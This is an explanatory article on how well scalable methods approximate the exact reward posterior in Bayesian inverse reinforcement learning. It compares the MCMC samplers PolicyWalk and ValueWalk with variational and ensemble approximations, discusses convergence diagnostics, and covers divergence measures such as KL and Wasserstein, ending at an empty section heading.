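# How closely scalable methods approximate the exact reward posterior in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

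## What is a reward posterior, and why is it approximated?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, according to how good it is for the agent. Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998, and researchers have since applied it to robots, driving and the behaviour of mice in mazes. Most of the large applications produce a single reward function. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which goes back to Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead produces a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. A robot with this distribution can avoid places where the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain, or ask for another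 demonstration there.

Nobody can compute the reward posterior exactly except in very small problems, so researchers use approximations that take less computation. These differ from the exact posterior in ways that sometimes matter.

### Rewards, returns and Q-values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ (the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$), a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. For a robot on an 8×8 board, the states are the 64 squares, the actions are moves, and some squares give more reward than others. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

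A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each reward shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The quantity that does most of the work in this field is the optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$: the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

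$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

If all the Q-values are known, a single subtraction gives the reward. Computing the Q-values from the reward is much harder because $Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. It requires solving the equations for every state and action together, which is the whole planning problem.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is given every part of the decision process except the reward (and, in some versions, the transition function). It is also given demonstrations, which list states an expert visited and the actions the expert took there.

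### From demonstrations to a distribution

To get from actions to rewards, the learner needs a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the expert picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a|s,r) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliable the expert is. Behaviour is fully random at $\beta=0$ and approaches the optimal policy as $\beta\to\infty$ (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In between, the modelled expert often makes small mistakes but rarely large ones. With $\beta=2$ and two actions, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time if their Q-values differ by 1, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

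Given the Q-values, the model treats the expert's choices as independent, so the probability of a whole set of demonstrations $D$ is the product of these terms, one for each demonstrated step. (Strictly, the transition probabilities belong in the product too, but they don't depend on the reward and cancel out.) Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior $p(r)$, which expresses what the learner believed about the reward beforehand:

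$$p(r|D) = \frac{p(D|r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

This is the exact posterior, but it is exact only given the prior and the model of the expert. If the demonstrator's errors don't follow the Boltzmann model, the exact posterior can put high probability on the wrong rewards, and better computation won't fix that.

The prior is a modelling choice. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution over a bounded range when there is no prior information about the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states probably have negligible reward. They suggest a Beta distribution, with peaks at both ends of the range, when a few goal states probably have high reward and the rest have low reward.

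### An example with two actions

The smallest interesting case has one decision and two actions, after which the episode ends. Nothing happens later, so each action's optimal Q-value is simply its reward, $r_1$ or $r_2$. Let the prior on each reward be an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let $\beta=2$, and suppose the expert faces the decision three times and picks action 1 every time. The likelihood is

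$$p(D|r_1,r_2) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}\right)^3, \qquad d = r_1 - r_2.$$

Only the difference $d$ appears in it. The natural thing to do is therefore to describe the two rewards by their difference $d$ and their sum $s=r_1+r_2$. Under the prior these are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 2. The demonstrations carry information about $d$ and none at all about $s$, so the two stay independent in the posterior and $s$ keeps exactly the distribution it started with. That leaves a one-dimensional integral for $d$, which a computer can do to any accuracy:

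| | Before the demonstrations | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Difference $d$: mean, variance | 0, 2 | 1.43, 0.78 |
| Sum $s$: mean, variance | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Reward $r_1$: mean, variance | 0, 1 | 0.72, 0.70 |
| Reward $r_2$: mean, variance | 0, 1 | −0.72, 0.70 |
| Correlation of $r_1$ and $r_2$ | 0 | 0.44 |
| Chance that action 2 is the better one | 50% | 3% |

The lower rows follow from the upper ones. Since $r_1=(s+d)/2$, the variance of $r_1$ is $(2+0.78)/4\approx0.70$. The covariance of the two rewards is $(2-0.78)/4\approx0.31$, so their correlation is 0.44.

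Three observations have nearly settled which action is better, but each reward on its own is still almost as uncertain as before, with a variance of 0.70, down from 1. The observations are mainly informative about how the two rewards compare, so if $r_1$ is low, $r_2$ is probably even lower. The posterior is also not quite Gaussian. The likelihood is close to zero for strongly negative values of $d$ and nearly constant for large positive ones, so the distribution of $d$ peaks near 1.13 and has a longer tail on the right.

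### Why the posterior stays wide

More demonstrations would give more information about $d$ but none about $s$. If the expert repeated the choice a million times, the frequencies would determine $d$ almost perfectly, but the variance of each reward would fall to 0.5 and no further, and the correlation between the rewards would be almost 1.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to two kinds of change, even when the learner knows the policy perfectly. The first, potential shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Successive added terms cancel along any path, so every action available in a state gains or loses the same amount and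 the expert's choices don't change. The second, which they named S'-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. It does not arise when the reward depends only on the state and the action, as it does here. Potential shaping usually remains possible, and in the two-action example it adds the same constant to both rewards, which is the direction $s$.

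The ambiguity is easier to recognise in a problem with many states. Suppose an expert walks straight to an exit square that ends the episode. The exit may be attractive, or every other square may be unpleasant and the expert may only want to leave them. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on a board of nine squares after 50 demonstrated steps. The exit's true reward was 10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative values for it. It allowed these only in combination with negative values elsewhere. The 0.44 in the table above reflects the same kind of dependence between rewards.

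Where the demonstrations don't distinguish between rewards, the prior alone determines their relative posterior probability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the set of rewards compatible with a known expert policy is unbounded, including under the Boltzmann model. A flat prior over all rewards, which Ramachandran and Amir list as an option, therefore puts no limit on how far the posterior can spread. A uniform prior on a bounded cube limits the spread, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it makes some expert policies more probable than others before any demonstrations are observed. The "right" width for a reward posterior can therefore only be defined relative to a stated prior.

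All of this would hold with unlimited data, but real demonstrations are few, which widens the posterior further. The main gridworld test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses five demonstrations of five steps on boards of 64 squares, so the expert stands on at most 25 squares and often fewer. The learner has only indirect evidence about the rest, for instance that the expert could have headed for some distant square and didn't.

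### The price of an exact answer

The posterior has no closed form except in a few special cases. The classic way to approximate it is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms whose samples converge to a target distribution. At each step, a simple version proposes a small change to the current reward function, then accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the posterior densities at the new and old reward functions. The constant $p(D)$ cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it.

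Sampling still requires evaluating the likelihood, which contains $Q^*$, so a naive sampler has to solve the planning problem from scratch for every reward it tries, including those it rejects. This isn't an issue in the two-action example, which involves no planning, but it is already serious on a board. The original sampler, PolicyWalk, saves work by updating the previous solution instead of starting over. Even so, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues report that it needed 0.86 seconds for each effectively independent sample with 9 states and 246 seconds with 144. At 246 seconds each, a thousand samples take nearly three days.

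Solving the planning problem again for every proposed reward is impractical when representing the Q-values requires a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that training a deep Q-network easily takes hours and that a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times. At two hours a run, five thousand proposals would take more than a year. The problem persists despite faster hardware, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still gives the inner round of planning as the reason MCMC over rewards takes so much computation.

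One way to avoid the planning step is to change the data. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) inferred the reward from preferences between pairs of demonstrations instead of from the expert's individual actions. The likelihood of a preference depends only on the total reward along each demonstration, so computing it requires no planning. With a reward that was linear in features learned beforehand, they drew 100,000 posterior samples in five minutes on a laptop. But this is a different posterior because it is based on different evidence, and someone has to supply the comparisons.

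Another way is to propose Q-values and use the Bellman equation to compute the rewards from them, which is easier than computing Q-values from rewards. The MCMC method ValueWalk does this. It avoids the inner planning problem, but MCMC is still generally slow. On three standard control tasks, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while a variational method took between one and five minutes.

### The cheaper substitutes, and which of their errors matter

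Four families of approximation are common in the literature. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar) and the more recent QVIRL (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues) both use this method. Ensemble methods train several reward models from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Dropout uses a single network, randomly switches off some of its units during both training and prediction, and takes the spread of its predictions over repeated passes. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable reward and centers a Gaussian there, with a width set by the curvature of the log posterior at that point.

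*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to a reward posterior learned from expert behaviour. Ensembles and dropout are more commonly used for rewards learned from pairwise preferences. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tests both as approximations to the reward posterior in that setting. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for the reward models behind language models, describes ensembles as the predominant choice.

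None of the four gives the exact posterior in general, but an error in the posterior need not change what an agent does. Skalse and colleagues similarly regard ambiguity about the reward as harmless when every compatible reward leads to the same outcome in the application at hand. In the two-action example, an approximation could get $d$ exactly right but give the sum $s$ a variance of 0.2 instead of 2. It would be badly overconfident about both rewards, but an agent that has to pick action 1 or action 2 would lose nothing, because its choice depends only on $d$. The error can matter if the agent may also do nothing for a guaranteed reward of 0. The exact posterior then gives a chance of about 20% that action 1 is worse than doing nothing, while the approximation gives 6%. An agent that maximises expected reward still takes action 1 under either distribution. A cautious agent that refuses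 any action with more than a 10% chance of being worse than nothing would decline action 1 under the exact posterior and take it under the approximate one.

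## When can MCMC samples stand in for the exact posterior?

Because researchers cannot compute the exact posterior, they test a fast approximation by comparing it with a large set of MCMC samples, called the reference posterior. Any error in the samples distorts the comparison. In theory the samples converge to the exact posterior if the sampler runs for long enough, but Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the behaviour of these algorithms after a finite time "can be almost arbitrarily bad".

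There is fairly good evidence that MCMC samples can stand in for the exact posterior on small boards with known transition probabilities. The evidence is weaker for the larger boards that the main comparisons rely on.

### PolicyWalk: propose a reward, then plan

PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir built, lays a grid over the space of reward functions, with one dimension per state, and takes a random walk on it. It starts from a random reward function and the optimal policy for it. Each step then goes as follows:

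1. Pick a neighbouring grid point as the proposed reward.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. This takes only linear algebra, because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards.
3. If some action now beats the policy's choice in any state, update the policy. The old policy is usually almost right, so a few rounds of improvement are enough.
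4. Move to the proposed reward with probability $\min(1, \text{new density}/\text{old density})$. Otherwise stay put.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and $N$ states, the walk gets within $\epsilon$ of its target in $O(N^2\log 1/\epsilon)$ steps, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks like $1/N$. With rewards this small, the log density varies only by a bounded amount over the whole space, whatever the value of $N$, so the theorem covers only nearly flat posteriors, which are easy to sample. Ramachandran and Amir don't regard the condition as a real restriction, since one can scale the rewards up afterwards, but doing so gives the posterior for a less reliable expert than the user intended. Chan and van der Schaar add that the bound fails for infinite state spaces and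 soon becomes vacuous as finite ones grow.

In their original formula, Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of the Boltzmann model as a constant, although it depends on the reward. If the formula is taken literally, the likelihood in the earlier example with two actions and three observations becomes $e^{6r_1}$, and the posterior mean of $r_1$ is 6 instead of 0.72. Bajgar and colleagues, who introduced ValueWalk in 2024, keep the denominator.

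### ValueWalk: propose Q-values, then subtract

ValueWalk runs the calculation in the other direction. For a finite problem with known transition probabilities, it evaluates a proposal like this:

1. Propose a vector $Q$ with one optimal Q-value for each state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state according to $Q$. Build the matrix $P$ whose entry for the pairs $(s,a)$ and $(s',a')$ is $p(s'|s,a)$ if $a'$ is the best action in $s'$, and zero otherwise.
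3. Recover the rewards as $R=(I-\gamma P)Q$, which is the Bellman equation rearranged.
4. Compute the prior density of $Q$ as $p_R(R)\,\det(I-\gamma P)$, where $p_R$ is the prior over rewards.
5. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations directly from $Q$ and multiply it by the prior density.

The sampler then accepts or rejects $Q$ and $R$ together. If the reward depends only on the state, the sampler proposes one value per state instead, so that there are as many values as rewards.

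Step 4 needs the determinant because the prior is a density over rewards, while the sampler moves among Q-values, and converting rewards to Q-values stretches some regions more than others. Suppose there is one state with two actions: staying, which pays $r_1$ and leads back to the same state, and leaving, which pays $r_2$ and ends the episode. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and give both rewards independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Staying forever is worth $10r_1$, so staying is optimal when $10r_1 > r_2$, which by symmetry has a prior probability of 50%. The determinant is 0.1 where staying is optimal and 1 where leaving is. A sampler that omits it gives staying ten times too much weight relative to leaving, which raises the prior probability that staying is optimal from 50% to 91%.

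Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless report that leaving out the determinant did not significantly change their samples. The two results are compatible because the determinant changes only when the optimal policy changes, and with many demonstrations on a small board, most of the posterior probably lies on a few similar policies. Leaving it out is riskier with 25 demonstrated steps on 64 squares, where the best action in many squares is still uncertain.

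Bajgar and colleagues prove that the sampler targets the right distribution when the determinant is included. They show that if the chain over Q-values satisfies detailed balance for its posterior, so does the accompanying chain over rewards. Detailed balance means that, in the long run, a chain moves from any point A to any point B as often as from B to A.

None of the five steps involves planning, so the gradient of the posterior density also takes little compute. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses this gradient to make proposals that can be far from the current $Q$ and still have a good chance of acceptance. It treats the current $Q$ as a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest, gives the ball a random push, follows it for a while, and proposes its final position. ValueWalk uses a variant called the no-U-turn sampler, which chooses the length of each path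 automatically.

Bajgar and colleagues timed the samplers on three boards. Successive MCMC samples resemble each other, so a fair comparison counts effective samples, each of which is the amount of output that carries as much information as one independent draw.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
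| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of about 13, and working with Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. At these rates, ValueWalk takes about an hour to produce 5,000 effective samples, while PolicyWalk takes two weeks.

The exactness does not carry over to continuous states, where the chain runs over the weights of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. The algorithm evaluates the prior only at a chosen set of states and actions and includes no determinant. Bajgar and colleagues call the resulting density approximate. An exact reference posterior is therefore available only for small, finite problems.

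### Do the two samplers agree?

The main test used the nine-square board mentioned earlier, which also has an obstacle worth −30 next to the exit. The prior on each reward was Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Bajgar and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with ValueWalk after 100 warm-up steps, and a million with the original PolicyWalk because its samples are much more correlated.

They compared the two sets with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. All nine rewards had p-values above 0.2, so the tests found no significant difference. If each sampler contributed a thousand independent draws, a p-value that high means the two curves are never more than about five percentage points apart.

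PolicyWalk solves the planning problem for each reward and needs no determinant, so its agreement with ValueWalk is evidence that ValueWalk's conversion from Q-values to rewards has no serious mistake. But the tests compared the posteriors one reward at a time, so they could have missed differences in how the rewards vary together.

### What exact posteriors look like

On this board, the posterior is far from a round Gaussian. The obstacle's reward is strongly skewed, some pairs of rewards are tightly correlated, and in some pairwise plots the samples end at a sharp edge. In nearly all samples, the obstacle has a lower reward than the two squares below it, which fits the expert's detour around the obstacle.

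The sharp edges come from the scale of the prior. With Bajgar and colleagues' default rationality coefficient of 3, an expert with two actions picks the better one 95% of the time when the Q-values differ by only 1, which is tiny next to a prior standard deviation of 10. Each clear choice by the expert therefore nearly rules out the rewards under which another action would have been better, and leaves the rest of the prior almost unchanged. Similarly, if the prior standard deviation in the two-action example were 10 instead of 1, the posterior of the difference $d$ would be almost exactly the right half of a bell curve, and the chance that action 2 is better would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

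In the 2026 QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues ran ValueWalk on a similar board with an exit worth 100, slippery moves and a prior standard deviation of 66. Many of the reward distributions again had a longer tail on the negative side, while the state-value distributions were closer to Gaussian. Five of the nine rewards had posterior standard deviations between 40 and 64, so the demonstrations had narrowed their distributions only modestly.

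They conclude there that a Gaussian prior leads to a posterior "reasonably close to Gaussian", whereas the 2024 paper called its posterior clearly non-Gaussian. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of plot, because a histogram of a single reward averages over all the others, which blurs edges that are obvious in a plot of two rewards.

### The softmax in place of the maximum

The detailed balance theorem relies on the Bellman equation with a true maximum. The version of ValueWalk that Bajgar and colleagues ran uses a softmax instead, because a softmax is differentiable everywhere. The softmax replaces the highest Q-value in the next state with an average of all the Q-values in that state, weighted in proportion to $e^{\eta Q}$ for some large $\eta$.

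The average is never above the maximum, so the recovered rewards are slightly too high. The error is at most $0.28\gamma/\eta$ with two actions and $0.72\gamma/\eta$ with five. With $\eta=10$ and five actions, it stays below 0.08, which hardly matters if the prior standard deviation is 10.

With a true maximum, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution for the optimal Q-values under each reward function, but the softmax version can have more than one. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives an example with two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.98$ in which the same reward has two solutions. The proof for ValueWalk assumes that the reward determines the Q-values, so it doesn't cover such a case. The determinant $\det(I-\gamma P)$ is also slightly off, because it leaves out how the softmax weights change with $Q$.

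Asadi and Littman propose an alternative, mellowmax, that would solve both problems. It is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\omega Q}$, divided by $\omega$. They prove that it always gives a single solution. Its derivatives are exactly the softmax weights, so $\det(I-\gamma P)$ is again the correct factor. However, its gap below the maximum is somewhat larger, up to $1.6/\omega$ with five actions.

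For the nine-square board, the agreement with PolicyWalk suggests none of this had much effect. On larger boards, the argument has to depend on $\eta$ being large.

### Have the chains converged?

A sampler with the right target can still stop too early. The usual diagnostic is $\hat R$, which compares several chains from different starting points:

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}}$$

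Here $N$ is the number of draws per chain, $W$ is the average variance within a chain, and $B$ is $N$ times the variance of the chain means. If the chains explore different regions, their means differ, so $B$ is large and $\hat R$ is well above 1. Bajgar and colleagues report $\hat R\le 1.01$ for every reward on the nine-square board. This matches the limit of 1.01 recommended by Vehtari and colleagues, which is much stricter than the older limit of 1.1.

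However, Bajgar and colleagues cite the 1992 version of $\hat R$, which compares the chain means and so can miss a chain with the right mean but the wrong spread. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one with only a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional $\hat R$ did not detect the problem. Pooling those chains would make the variance about 17% too small, which matters because the reference is meant to show how wide the posterior is. The rank-based $\hat R$ that Vehtari and colleagues propose does detect the faulty chain. They also recommend at least four chains, an effective sample size above 400, and separate checks for the tails.

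No diagnostic fully establishes that MCMC chains have converged. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem" and propose a version of $\hat R$ that checks each quantile separately. The reporting for ValueWalk is also incomplete, since the 2024 paper doesn't give the number of chains, and the QVIRL paper gives neither that number nor $\hat R$ for its reference samples.

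Ramachandran and Amir call reward posteriors "typically multimodal", meaning that they have several peaks. This is a particular worry for MCMC because a chain that starts near one peak may never cross the improbable region to another. If all the chains start near the same peak, $\hat R$ will not reveal the problem. Separate peaks are more likely under a Beta prior, which favours very high and very low rewards, than under the Gaussian priors in the ValueWalk and QVIRL gridworlds. On the nine-square board, the samples for the exit's reward range from positive to mildly negative, so the chain apparently moved easily between the two explanations of the expert's behaviour, an attractive exit and unpleasant squares elsewhere.

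Directions that the data don't constrain can also slow a sampler down. Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes*, had already sampled value functions instead of rewards, with a different model of the expert's errors. In their model, adding a constant to every value leaves the likelihood unchanged, and so does rescaling the values together with the noise. In some of their examples, a standard sampler had not converged after many iterations. It converged once they added a quick step that shifts and rescales the sampler's auxiliary variables.

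### Sampling noise

Even a perfect sampler leaves some error because it returns a finite number of draws. The error in a posterior mean is roughly the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent draws, so 5,000 independent draws give an error of about 1.4% of a standard deviation.

Sampling noise also sets a floor on the measured distance between distributions. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Two independent sets of 5,000 draws from the same one-dimensional Gaussian are about 0.026 standard deviations apart, although the true distance is zero. For the joint distribution of 64 rewards, the floor is far higher because 5,000 points are very sparse in 64 dimensions. The QVIRL comparison uses ValueWalk as the reference, so ValueWalk's distance is exactly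 0.000. A second ValueWalk run would have shown how much of the other methods' distance is noise.

These samplers are often run with far fewer draws. For active learning, where the learner chooses where to request the next demonstration, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) ran 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 samples and kept every other one. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes 200 samples thinned to 50. Fifty samples may be enough to choose the next demonstration, but the worst 10% of them is only five, too few to judge the tail of an approximation.

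### Independent checks

Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rank possible references by reliability in *posteriordb*, a database of reference posteriors for testing inference algorithms. Known analytic answers come first, then independent draws, and MCMC samples that have passed further checks are the last resort. For most reward posteriors, these MCMC samples are the only option, but better references exist for very small problems.

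Numerical integration on a grid is the cleanest option when few rewards are unknown. With 50 grid points per reward, three unknown rewards need 125,000 evaluations, which is easy, but nine need about $2\times10^{15}$. On one small board in the QVIRL paper, the learner knows all but one of the rewards almost exactly. A one-dimensional integral would have given nearly the exact posterior there, but Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk as the reference for that board too.

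In an early check, Ramachandran and Amir generated many reward functions for a problem with 16 states, kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and plotted the rewards of two states next to PolicyWalk's samples. The two scatter plots look similar, but Ramachandran and Amir give no numerical measure of the match.

Running a second sampler is the most practical check for larger boards. Bajgar and colleagues report agreement between PolicyWalk and ValueWalk only for nine states, although they timed both samplers on 36 and 144 states. Going by those timings, PolicyWalk with HMC would take one to five hours to produce a thousand effective samples on a 64-square board. That is too slow for all 100 boards in the QVIRL comparison but feasible for a handful.

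The only evidence about ValueWalk's accuracy on those 100 boards is its coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value. As in simulation-based calibration, when true rewards are repeatedly drawn from the prior and an expert is simulated for each, the exact posterior's 90% intervals must contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run. ValueWalk's 90% intervals contained it 88.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

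That is close to 90%, but three standard errors too low. The shortfall may come from a mismatch between the prior and the boards rather than from the sampler. When Bajgar and colleagues generated the boards, they made the 10% of squares with the highest rewards terminal. The learner is told which squares are terminal, but its prior doesn't account for their higher rewards, so even the exact posterior might not reach 90%. The test is also lenient, because a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would pass it.

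## How should the gap between two reward posteriors be measured?

The many ways to compare an approximate posterior with a reference posterior often give conflicting results, so a ranking of methods depends on the measure used.

A small example shows most of the differences. Suppose only one reward $r$ is unknown and its exact posterior $p$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An approximation $q$ has the same mean but standard deviation $k$. The main case below is $k=0.5$, where $q$ is half as wide as $p$.

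| $k$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ | Wasserstein-1 | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 47.2 | 0.72 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 59% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 99.9% |

### KL divergence, in both directions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ is the average log ratio of the two densities over draws from $q$:

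$$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)=\int q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}\,dr.$$

Swapping the distributions gives $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$, an average over draws from $p$. For the Gaussians in the table,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)=\frac{k^2-1}{2}-\ln k,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)=\frac{1/k^2-1}{2}+\ln k.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ are both zero only when the distributions are identical, but they penalise different errors. As $k$ shrinks and $q$ narrows, $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ grows only logarithmically, because draws from $q$ all land where $p$ is also high. $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ grows like $1/k^2$, because many draws from $p$ land where $q$ has almost no density.

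The two directions of the KL divergence also need different inputs. Computing $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ requires the density of the exact posterior, including the unknown constant $p(D)$. That constant is the same for every approximation to a given posterior, so we can compare approximations, and variational methods can minimise the divergence, without knowing it. Computing $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ requires samples from the exact posterior and a formula for the density of $q$. Averaging $\log q$ over a set of ValueWalk samples is enough to rank approximations by this divergence.

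A small KL divergence does not guarantee an accurate mean or variance. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak et al., 2019) gives an example in which a standard Gaussian $q$ approximates a heavy-tailed $t$-distribution $p$. $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ stays below 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the example above, yet the exact variance can exceed the approximate variance by any factor. With another pair of distributions, the divergence stays below 0.9, but the approximate mean can be off by any number of the exact distribution's standard deviations.

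Cases this extreme require heavy tails. In the gridworld comparisons, the prior is Gaussian and the likelihood never exceeds 1, so the posterior's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's and only milder cases can occur.

KL divergence has one property that is convenient here. Huggins and colleagues note that it doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of variables. Rewards and optimal Q-values determine each other through the Bellman equation, so the KL divergence between two posteriors is the same whether one writes them in terms of rewards or Q-values. (The conversion has kinks where the best action changes, but these have probability zero.)

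### Wasserstein distance

Written as a formula, the Wasserstein-1 distance introduced earlier is

$$W_1(q,p)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing draws $x$ from $q$ with draws $y$ from $p$. For one reward and two equally large sets of samples, the calculation is simple: sort both sets, pair them in order, and average the gaps. For the Gaussians in the table it gives $0.80\,|1-k|$.

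This measure needs only samples and has the same units as the reward. It also gives the guarantee that KL lacks. Huggins and colleagues prove that if the Wasserstein-1 distance is $\epsilon$, the error in the posterior mean is at most $\epsilon$. To bound the error in the standard deviation as well, they use the Wasserstein-2 distance, the square root of the average squared distance. In the example, the Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.5, which equals the error in the standard deviation.

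The bound on the mean also gives a bound on expected returns. The expected return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the mean rewards, with weights that add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount rate. If the joint distance between two reward posteriors is $\epsilon$, the expected returns of any fixed policy under the two posteriors differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\epsilon$ when $\gamma=0.9$.

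However, very different errors can produce the same distance. An approximation with the right width but a mean that is off by 0.4 also has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.40. Its 90% interval contains the true reward 87% of the time, compared with 59% for the approximation that is too narrow. An approximation that collapses to a single point and one that is twice as wide as it should be both have a distance of 0.80, but only the collapsed one is overconfident.

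The Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the distance by ten but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. A Wasserstein distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the width of the posterior is reported with it.

With several rewards, averaging the distances for each single reward misses errors in how the rewards are correlated, which a distance between the joint distributions would include. In the earlier example with two actions, the rewards had a correlation of 0.44. An approximation that gave each reward exactly the right distribution but treated them as independent would have an average distance of zero, yet it would put the chance that action 2 is better at about 11% instead of 3%. The Wasserstein distances that Bajgar and colleagues report for boards with 64 rewards are, judging by their size, averages over single rewards,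 so they don't measure errors in correlation.

### The log density of the true reward

In simulations the true reward is known, so one can compare posteriors by the log density each assigns to it, where higher is better. This requires a formula for the approximation's density, or a smoothed estimate of it from samples, but no reference posterior.

The log density of the true reward is a fair score on average, because if the true reward is drawn from the exact posterior $p$, no approximation $q$ has a higher expected log density than $p$ itself. The expected log density is −1.42 for $p$ and −2.23 for the approximation with $k=0.5$, and the difference of 0.81 is $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$.

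A single case is almost useless, though. Half the time, the true reward is within 0.68 of zero, and the approximation scores higher than the exact posterior because it is more concentrated there. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, warn against tests with one true value for a related reason. In their example, a program mistakenly uses variances of 10 instead of 1. Its posterior is about three times too wide, so the true value falls well inside it and the faulty program looks better than the correct one.

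A method can have a good average log density even if it ignores the demonstrations. On the 64-square boards in the QVIRL paper, true rewards come from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A method that simply returned this prior would have an expected log density of −2.52 per reward, only 0.09 below the −2.43 average of ValueWalk, the reference. A score close to ValueWalk's is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what it should from the demonstrations. There is strong evidence of overconfidence or bias if the score is far below −2.52.

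### Coverage and simulation-based calibration

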